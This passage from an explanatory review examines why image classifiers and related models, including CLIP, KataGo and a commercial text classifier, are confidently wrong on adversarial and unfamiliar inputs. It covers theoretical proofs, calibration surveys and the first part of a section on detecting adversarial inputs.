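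Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which limits the growth of the logits. Galloway and colleagues argue that its absence is a large part of the problem. They hold that an overconfident model is more likely to be vulnerable, whereas the usual description is that adversarial examples cause overconfidence. In their view, modern networks have far more capacity than their training data can constrain, so they give confident answers throughout a space that the data never covered.

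Galloway and colleagues turned faint noise into fooling images with a gradient search like that of Nguyen and colleagues. Published networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, including those that had undergone adversarial training, classified the images with 100% confidence. Galloway and colleagues then trained a small digit network with strong weight decay and repeated the search. This time the images looked like plausible digits, and the network classified them with only about 35% to 52% confidence.

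On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, the network that combined weight decay with adversarial training classified only 56% of ordinary test images correctly, 31.7 percentage points below the best published defence. A larger network retrained with stronger weight decay than usual stayed below 30% accuracy. The experiments also don't establish that overconfidence causes vulnerability. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which reduces both the confidence and the shift $\varepsilon m n$, so the linear explanation also predicts that overconfidence and vulnerability occur together.

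### Confidence far from the training data

High confidence far from the training data follows mathematically from the design of ReLU networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, including those with average or max pooling. The proof doesn't cover networks with attention layers, which are not piecewise linear.

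On each linear piece, the network's logits have the form $f(x) = Vx + a$, where row $v_k$ of the matrix $V$ holds the weights for class $k$ and $a_k$ is a constant. The theorem assumes that no piece has two identical rows, which would mean that two classes respond to the input in exactly the same way. Then for almost any input $x$ and any small number $\delta$, there is a factor $\alpha$ and a class $k$ such that

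$$p_k(\alpha x) \geq 1-\delta$$

where $p_k(\alpha x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ for the scaled input. As $\alpha$ grows, the confidence approaches 100%. In other words, multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes the network as confident as one likes. The proof takes four steps.

1. Each ReLU is either on or off, so there are only finitely many on–off patterns, and the network is linear wherever the pattern stays the same. These regions have flat boundaries and are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.
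2. Follow the ray $\alpha x$ outwards from the origin. It can't leave a convex region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $v_k^\top x$. One class, $k^*$, has the steepest slope. Two classes can tie only if $x$ lies exactly on a particular plane through the origin, and such inputs have zero volume. This is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input.
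4. The lead of $k^*$ over every other class $l$ is $\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)^\top x + a_{k^*} - a_l$, which grows without limit. The softmax gives $k^*$ a probability of 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of $e^{-\text{lead}}$ over the other classes, and every term in that sum shrinks to zero.

Suppose there are two classes and the lead in the last region is $0.5\alpha - 3$. At $\alpha = 6$, the classes are level and the confidence is 50%. At $\alpha = 16$, the lead is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%. At $\alpha = 26$, the lead is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%.

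Temperature scaling can't fix this, because dividing the logits by $T$ just slows the lead's growth by a factor of $T$. With a temperature of 5 in the same example, the confidence still reaches 99.995%, but at a factor of 106 instead of 26. Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold also fails, since the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 100%. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. Their proof covers methods that use the softmax probabilities, but a rule that rejected abnormally large logits would catch the most distant inputs. An attacker could usually get around it by stopping earlier on the ray, where the lead is large enough for high confidence but still normal for a photograph.

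The theorem requires inputs that can grow indefinitely, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of random noise and found the smallest scaling factor that brought the network to 99.9% confidence, repeating this 10,000 times for each dataset. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, so the researchers then clipped the values to the permitted range and measured the confidence again.

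| Training data | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | Share still above 95% confidence after cutting back |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Confidence stayed above 95% for nearly all the images when their pixel values were limited to the valid range, so the problem also affects valid inputs. But the images were unusual. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values past the maximum, so the CIFAR-10 images must have been mostly white. Even networks that the researchers had trained to be unsure on noise, using a method called ACET, reached 99.9% confidence when the noise was multiplied by a large enough factor.

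Noise that stays within the pixel range doesn't always cause high confidence. On smoothed noise, the ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of 46.3% and the CIFAR-10 network 82.5%. When the researchers searched within 0.3 of each noise image, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, for the image that produced the highest confidence, both averages rose to 100.0%. Scaling up an input and running a directed search can both reach a confident region, but the search needs a much smaller change to the input.

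The theorem is better evidence about fooling images than about adversarial examples, because it is about inputs far from the data and the altered panda is very close to a real photograph. In both cases, though, moving in a straight line through a linear region changes the logits at a constant rate, with nothing to make the confidence fall again.

### Networks that lose confidence with distance

High confidence far from the data is not a property of all classifiers. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares an input with stored examples, and its response fades as the distance from them grows. For training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the logit of class $k$ is

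$$z_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ki} \exp(-\gamma d_i^2)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the input $x$ to training example $x_i$, $c_{ki}$ is a learned weight and $\gamma$ sets how fast the response fades. Hein and colleagues proved a matching theorem for such networks. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, and let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. If

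$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\delta)}\right)$$

then the probability of every class lies within $\delta$ of $1/K$, which is an even split. The reason is that every exponential in the sum is at most $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so no two logits can differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. Far from the data, all the logits become nearly equal and the softmax divides the probability evenly. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, any input more than about 2.64 from every training example gets a confidence between 9% and 11%.

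Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple RBF network on MNIST. The fast gradient sign attack with an epsilon of 0.25 made it misclassify 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Its average confidence could fall below 10% because the network gave each class a separate probability instead of using a softmax. The network also gave no class a probability above 50% on any of 10,000 samples of random noise.

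This network made many errors, but a threshold on its confidence would have rejected the typical mistake. The test was mild, though, because a single step that raises the loss isn't designed to produce a confident wrong answer. An attacker could presumably produce one by moving a digit close to the stored pattern of another class, but that would take a larger change, and the digit might start to look like the other class to people as well.

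RBF networks classify too poorly to have replaced ordinary ones. An RBF unit responds only to inputs near one point, so it doesn't recognise a digit that has moved a few pixels to the side. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, which helps it recognise new examples but also makes it respond strongly to unfamiliar inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both in deeper networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every version that resisted the attack had a high error rate even on its own training data. They summarise the problem as "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." In 2018, Hein and colleagues still described proving a guarantee like the RBF theorem for a class of neural networks as an open problem.

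### Learning what inputs look like

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the high confidence on fooling images to what a classifier learns. A discriminative model learns only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. It divides the whole input space between the classes, including the parts with no training examples. The region it assigns to "starfish" can therefore be much larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy, and an image deep inside the larger region may get high confidence without looking like a starfish.

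Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the regions of image space that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network gave a chosen class more than 90% confidence, and collected many such images. They then estimated how many independent directions the images varied in. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while natural photographs of a class varied in only about 10. On ImageNet, the estimate was over 130,000 of 150,528.

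The result extends to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. Its region for a string of random letters was as high-dimensional as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 image networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. This is a correlation, so it can't show which causes which.

A small ball has as many dimensions as the room around it, so the number of dimensions does not show how much of the space the images fill. The search also started from noise that already varied in nearly every direction, so a number near the maximum mainly means that the noise needed little change to be classified as any class. This is still strong evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' claim that images classified confidently as any class can be reached from almost any starting point.

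A generative model might avoid the problem. It learns the joint probability

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

and so also estimates $p(x)$, how likely the input itself is. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such a model could discount its confidence whenever $p(x)$ was low. They couldn't test this on ImageNet because generative models could not yet handle images of that size.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already attacked a generative model for MNIST, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine. It misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of the altered ones. This shows that generative training alone doesn't prevent misclassification, but the researchers did not report whether the model's $p(x)$ was low for the altered digits, which is what the proposal depends on.

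In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested $p(x)$ itself and found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. A rule that rejected unlikely inputs would therefore have kept the house numbers. The researchers suspect that the models captured low-level statistics rather than what the pictures show. For one family of models, they showed that the effect would persist whatever values the parameters took. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that such failures are most likely when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

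In high dimensions, an input can have a high likelihood without being typical. A bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, yet nearly every sample lies about 55 standard deviations away from it. A point at the centre would have a higher likelihood than any real sample and still be completely abnormal. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data instead of merely high. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from 2018. The findings therefore count against flagging inputs simply because $p(x)$ is low, but not against every method that models the inputs. None of these tests involved an attacker trying to make an input look typical.

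### Real but fragile evidence

The theories so far treat the confidence as a fault that arises when the network extrapolates to inputs for which it has no evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that images contain patterns, such as faint textures people don't notice, that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Training for accuracy encourages a network to use these patterns. An attacker can then replace the panda's faint patterns with a gibbon's, and the network confidently classifies the image as a gibbon because those patterns are strong evidence for a gibbon in its training data.

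Their best-known experiment, as described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), used deliberately wrong labels. The researchers altered images so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, then labelled each image with that class. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet a network trained on these images learned to classify unaltered images correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained something useful for recognising the real classes.

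If this is right, a network would have to stop using patterns that improve its accuracy to become robust, and correcting a flaw in its confidence wouldn't be enough. The theory also explains why different networks make the same mistakes, since the patterns are in the data and any network can learn them.

The theory doesn't seem to explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit fragile patterns and others do not, and that robustness tests should separate the two. It proposes using a group of networks to measure how far an attack manipulates such patterns. The theory also has difficulty with random noise. When a maxout network misclassified noise, it labelled it a five nearly half the time, though it is hard to see what real evidence for a five the noise could contain.

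### Features that share space

Researchers have recently looked for the cause inside the network. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives a minimal example in which two features share a single number, with the first adding 1 to it and the second subtracting 1. A later layer can recover either feature when it appears alone, but when both appear, the total is 0 and both seem to be absent. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both occur together in only one in 10,000, so the network can represent an extra feature with few errors on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can deliberately create inputs that contain both.

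In larger networks, the overlaps between features can add up much as pixel changes do in the linear explanation. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others, and an attacker activates each of those by 0.1. Each one then adds 0.005 of interference to the first feature, for a total of 1.0.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks that had to represent many classes in a narrow layer. They used the overlaps between classes to calculate the most damaging change to the input, then compared it with the changes an ordinary attack produced. The two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. When the layer was wide enough to keep the classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced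 no adversarial examples.

The effect was weaker in realistic networks. The researchers added a narrow layer to vision transformers, a common type of image network, and checked whether the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes had to share two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten. The network with two dimensions was also less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it complements other explanations.

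Another of their results conflicts with Galloway and colleagues' advice. In a transformer without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay reduced the number of effective dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong weight decay may therefore reduce confidence on noise while pushing classes closer together inside the network. The two studies used different networks and measured different things, so they don't settle whether weight decay helps overall.

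Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they increased superposition by making features rarer, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They also suggest that the alterations in the mislabelled-image experiment could work by activating overlapping combinations of useful features, so its results are consistent with both their theory and the one based on fragile patterns.

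In ResNet18, a real network, the researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to control superposition there. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity down into separate features, and found that the reconstructions were more accurate for robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the evidence is indirect, since robust networks might be easier to reconstruct for some other reason. In the last group of layers, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images did. This fits the theory, but any attack that disturbs the network widely could have the same effect.

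These studies measured errors, attack directions and internal activity, but not confidence. Interference can explain how a small change to the input produces a large shift in the logits. That shift then leads to near-certainty in the same way as in the linear explanation.

Superposition and fragile patterns may be parts of one explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. Its experiments include one on an artificial dataset in which the researchers chose which features were fragile. The features that networks dropped had more interference on average than those they kept. On this account, Gorton and Lewis's robust networks could have less superposition because they lost fragile features, and the reduction would not by itself show that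 superposition had made the original networks vulnerable.

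## Surveys of trained models and failures in systems in use

If training keeps enlarging a network's logits after the network has learned its training data, it should be overconfident on ordinary test images as well as adversarial ones. Researchers have tested this prediction on hundreds of trained networks since 2017. Networks from around 2017 were generally overconfident, but several newer ones are underconfident.

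### Overconfidence on ordinary images

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with ResNet-110, a 110-layer network from 2016. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of these and two other networks, before and after temperature scaling.

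| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| News articles in 20 categories | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |

The old and new designs differ greatly in calibration only on CIFAR-100. Even there, the ResNet was better calibrated than LeNet after temperature scaling, so a single scaling factor could correct most of the ResNet's overconfidence.

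Calibration error was higher in networks that were deeper or wider, had less weight decay, or used batch normalisation, which standardises the activity inside a network during training. Adding weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. Guo and colleagues say they can't claim that any of these factors caused the problem, but one training run suggests how it arises. Late in the training of a ResNet on CIFAR-100, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy loss on the same images got worse. The network's probabilities were getting worse as its accuracy improved, as one would expect if its logits were still growing.

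### Newer architectures

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 models from 16 families and found no trend towards worse calibration in better networks. People had expected such a trend for a few years because of the results above. Two of the most accurate families, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, were also among the best calibrated. Neither relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters used in earlier image networks.

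Size and training data didn't explain the difference. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but better calibrated on badly corrupted ones. One ResNet-based model had a calibration error of 1.85% after temperature scaling, whether the first stage of its training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. The researchers suspect that the architecture matters most.

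They also found that whether more accurate models in the ResNet-based family had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins. A small difference in ECE between two models of different accuracy may therefore mean very little.

Minderer and colleagues compared two models by letting each decline to answer when it was least confident. One model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the other's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.9 points lower. Each abstention carried a fixed penalty, and each wrong answer carried a larger one. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty at abstention rates up to 70%, and the same held in the other model families they tried. So for an operator who can send doubtful cases to a person, making fewer mistakes matters more than a slightly better ECE, at least when the inputs are ordinary.

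In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly, with an ECE of 9.4%. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. An older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly, with an ECE of 3.8%.

When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the photographs with blur, noise, fog and similar effects, the older networks became worse calibrated as the damage increased, but the newer ones became better calibrated. This improvement does not show that the newer networks could tell that the images were bad. Hekler and colleagues explain that corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which brings the two closer together in an underconfident network. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time with an average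 confidence of 80%, and blur lowers both figures to 70%. The gap has vanished, even though confidence fell by only half as much as accuracy.

Recalibrating an underconfident network can make its calibration worse on corrupted inputs. Temperature scaling corrects underconfidence by using a temperature below 1, which raises the network's confidence on every input, including corrupted ones. At the two worst levels of corruption, it increased EVA's calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points compared with no recalibration.

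The comparison covers only six models and can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training, though one result points to training. After the researchers retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error when the images were corrupted. This fits poorly with Minderer and colleagues' emphasis on architecture. It also means engineers can't assume that a well-calibrated network will stay that way after they adapt it to a new task.

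So we can no longer safely generalise that neural networks are overconfident on ordinary photographs. These surveys do not establish how networks behave on adversarial inputs.

### Images that are easy to attack

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) used Carlini and Wagner's attack as a measuring tool. For each ordinary test image, they estimated the smallest change that would alter the network's label. They sorted the images by the size of that change into ten equal groups, then measured accuracy, confidence and ECE on the original images in each group.

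Three networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, were most often wrong on images where a tiny change was enough to alter the prediction. They were also less confident on these images, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group of images, from the easiest to attack to the hardest, and the gap was generally widest among the easiest. Among the hardest, the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was close to zero.

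The ImageNet network was a partial exception, since its predictions on the most easily attacked images were fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting may be the reason, but they didn't test this.

The two properties are plausibly linked because both involve the decision boundary. A small change can relabel an image only if the image lies near a boundary, where the top two classes should have similar probabilities. An overconfident network's probabilities become extreme within a short distance of the boundary, so it can assign a probability near 1 to a label that a small change to the image would alter. The researchers also trained each network five times and found that the probabilities varied much more between runs for the easily attacked images. This suggests that the training data did little to determine where the boundary should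 run near those images.

This result shows that softmax confidence before an attack partly reflects how fragile a prediction is, but understates that fragility. It doesn't show that low confidence would stay low under attack.

### Ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares the confidence under attack of 71 adversarially trained models with that of ordinary networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of models that resist attacks. Most of the models classify CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images, and a few classify ImageNet photographs.

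The first attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box method that repeatedly takes a small gradient step and then brings the image back within the perturbation budget. The second was Squares, a black-box method that randomly alters the image within the budget until the predicted label changes.

The ordinary networks were highly confident in nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Under PGD attack, their average confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones for both CIFAR datasets. The adversarially trained networks were less confident overall, and remained less confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

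For two of the architectures, Grabinski and colleagues give the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | No attack | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

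An AUROC of 0.09 means that in about 91% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher confidence. A system that accepted only this network's most confident answers would have selected the mistakes. Rejecting the most confident answers instead would discard the best predictions on ordinary images, and an attacker could evade this rule by stopping the attack sooner.

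Confidence remained useful for detecting the errors that Squares caused, even in the ordinary networks. Adversarial training brought little further advantage on average, which Grabinski and colleagues take as a sign that it overfits to gradient attacks like those used in training. Another possible explanation is that Squares, like DeepFool, stops as soon as the label changes, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss. Squares therefore tends to produce low-confidence errors, which are easier to detect even without adversarial training.

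Adversarial training lowered confidence, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of unaltered photographs correctly and none under PGD with a budget of 4/255. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 63.9% correctly without the attack and 42.2% under it. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained networks in the table were also slightly worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. On corrupted images, the adversarially trained models were less overconfident, but their confidence predicted errors less well when the corruption changed the colours, as fog and altered brightness do.

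A comparison of finished models can't prove that adversarial training caused the difference. Some of the RobustBench models, but none of the ordinary ones, had learned from extra images. Different teams trained the robust models with their own recipes, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the ordinary CIFAR models with a single recipe. The 71 comparisons also aren't independent, because robust models with the same architecture often shared one ordinary counterpart. This doubt applies less to the reversal under PGD, which was measured on the ordinary networks alone.

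Two design choices stood out among the robust models. One replaced the usual method of shrinking an image inside the network, and the other replaced ReLU with an activation function whose shape the network learns. With either change, confidence stayed high on right answers and was lower on wrong ones. The activation function result is interesting given Hein and colleagues' proof about ReLU networks, but it comes from a single model.

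### CLIP under attack

The networks on RobustBench learned a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with text and can classify images into any categories that someone describes in words. It turns the image and each description into a list of numbers scaled to length 1, then computes the logit for class $k$ as

$$z_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\tau}$$

where $v$ represents the image, $t_k$ represents the description and $\tau$ is a temperature that CLIP learned in training. The similarity $v \cdot t_k$ always lies between −1 and 1, so the logits can't grow without limit as they can in an ordinary ReLU network. But $\tau$ can be as small as 0.01. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 to "a photo of a cat", the logits are 30 and 25, and CLIP's confidence in "dog" is 99.3%. A shift of a few hundredths in the similarities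 is enough to reverse that answer with the same confidence.

Findings differ on how well CLIP is calibrated on non-adversarial inputs. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites a study by LeVine and colleagues that found CLIP miscalibrated when it classified images without further training.

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, tested CLIP under attack on 16 datasets, including everyday objects, food, aircraft, satellite images and tissue samples. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 64.5% on the original images to 3.5% under PGD, 4.1% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.5% under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

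They measured CLIP's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. One would hope for entropy to rise on attacked images. It fell on most of the 16 datasets, under all three attacks. CLIP was therefore usually more certain of answers that were almost all wrong than it had been of answers that were mostly right.

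None of the attacks was designed to lower the entropy. PGD, for instance, only raises the loss on the correct label. That loss has no upper limit, so PGD keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the predicted label has changed. In most of these datasets, the probability became more concentrated in the wrong classes. An attack designed to make the model certain would presumably lower the entropy further.

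Lu and colleagues call this a reliability gap that measuring accuracy alone would not reveal, and they propose a training method to close it. In unmodified CLIP, pretraining on a vast range of images did not produce a warning signal.

### Photographs that nobody altered

Classifiers also fail on real, unaltered photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, keeping only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. People recognise the objects. The ResNet-50 fails on this set because of how the images were chosen, but other networks failed too. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, classified only about 2% of the images correctly.

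Later models have overcome most of the difficulty. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *CoCa* that their image-text model classified 90.2% of the photographs correctly without training on ImageNet. The photographs exposed weaknesses of one generation of networks and no longer show the limits of strong models.

Newer networks were also better calibrated on these photographs. Hekler and colleagues found that older networks were overconfident on ordinary photographs and extremely overconfident on ImageNet-A. When a network gets nearly everything wrong, its expected calibration error (ECE) is almost the same as its average confidence, so a high ECE here means many confident mistakes. The newer networks had about the same ECE on ImageNet-A as on ordinary photographs, and ConvNeXt's was slightly lower on ImageNet-A. Recalibrating ConvNeXt and EVA on ordinary ImageNet images made their calibration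 on ImageNet-A worse.

ImageNet-A shows that confident errors can occur without artificial noise. It can't be used to estimate how common they are, because its collectors searched for failures. It is also a much weaker test than an attack, because the photographs are fixed and newer networks are tested on images selected to fool an older one. CLIP handles unusual photographs far better than a ResNet-50 does, but it still lost nearly all its accuracy when Lu and colleagues changed the pixels using a one-step attack tailored to it.

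### Go programs that lose while expecting to win

KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, uses a neural network to choose promising moves and to estimate its chance of winning from each position. This estimate serves the same purpose as a classifier's confidence, and it can be checked against the result of the game, which nobody can dispute.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays badly in general and human amateurs can defeat it. Its main strategy is to lead KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time, and its estimate of its chance of winning stays high until shortly before the capture, when the game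 is already lost. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without computer help.

Every move in the attack was legal, and none was a tiny alteration of another, so the attack doesn't depend on the pixel-level noise that image classifiers are sensitive to. KataGo had learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Its training therefore already included an opponent trying to win, but that opponent had the same weakness and could not exploit it.

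In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: training KataGo on hand-built positions illustrating the attack, alternating between training attackers and defenders, and replacing the network's architecture with a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it, and most of the effective new attacks were variations on the same ring. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a Go program ought to be easier to defend than a photograph classifier.

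### Jev, a classifier sold on its probabilities

A commercial case from 2026 involves no attacker. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, takes text and a list of possible answers and returns one of them, with a probability for each. Customers don't need to supply training examples. TypeSafe advertises that "All answers are accompanied with calibrated probabilities and confidence scores." According to its launch post, the company used the predictions of the largest external models as reference probabilities. Even if Jev matched those predictions perfectly, it would still have whatever calibration error those models have.

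Islam, a data engineer at the software company Verne, checked the claim in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (2026) by asking Jev to sort customers' messages into 77 categories from a public dataset. Jev got 79.5% right with an average confidence of 88.1%, and its ECE was 0.086. Its confidence scores were more reliable at the top of the scale than in the middle. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right, so about 13 were wrong. Only 44% of answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right.

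Islam cites an audit by Rafe and Das, who used Jev on police reports of road crashes in Texas and found it underconfident. No single temperature could correct both cases, because the banking messages need a value above 1 and the crash reports need one below 1.

Molas's argument about companies with different mixes of email gives reason to expect faults of this kind, because Jev has no access to the customer's data. Suppose a certain kind of email makes up 3% of all spam and 1% of all legitimate mail. Such an email has a 75% chance of being spam at a company where half of the mail is spam, but only a 25% chance at a company where a tenth of it is. Given the same instructions, Jev would return the same probability to both companies.

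The argument leaves open whether Jev would do better if its instructions included the missing information, but two tests suggest that it might not. Molas points to a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 92% chance of landing heads. In a similar test that Islam cites, Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time. In both cases the correct probability followed from the question, so a difference between TypeSafe's data and the customer's can't explain the error. However, these are odd tasks for a text classifier and weak evidence of how Jev sorts email.

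Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores that rank examples well, and recalibrating them on a few hundred of one's own labelled examples. In Islam's test, using 50 labelled messages to set a temperature lowered the typical expected calibration error (ECE) on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 lowered it only slightly further, to 0.058. Verne could have used labelled messages to choose a threshold that let Jev handle 58 to 60% of the messages alone, with 95% of those answers right.

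Some errors could not be corrected by either method. For 6.2% of the messages (about 76), Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0. Temperature scaling can't correct these errors because a probability of 0 stays 0 at any temperature.

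## Tests of detectors and uncertainty estimates against informed attackers

The failures so far mostly concern the confidence of a single network. But many different networks can fit the same training data and still disagree about an unfamiliar input. If the data do not determine the answer for an adversarial input, networks that fit the data should give different answers, even if each is confident in its own. A system could then use a rule, called a detector, that measures the disagreement and rejects the input if it exceeds a threshold.

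### Ways to measure disagreement

The cheapest method uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at every step to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally switch all the units back on after training. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, left the random switching on and ran each image through the network 50 times. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the list of class probabilities from run $t$ out of $T$, the uncertainty is

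$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\hat{y}_t\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t\Big\|^2$$

The uncertainty is the variance of the probabilities across runs, added up over the classes. If two runs give "cat" 95% and 85%, with the rest going to "dog", the uncertainty is 0.005. If they give "cat" 90% and 10%, it is 0.32.

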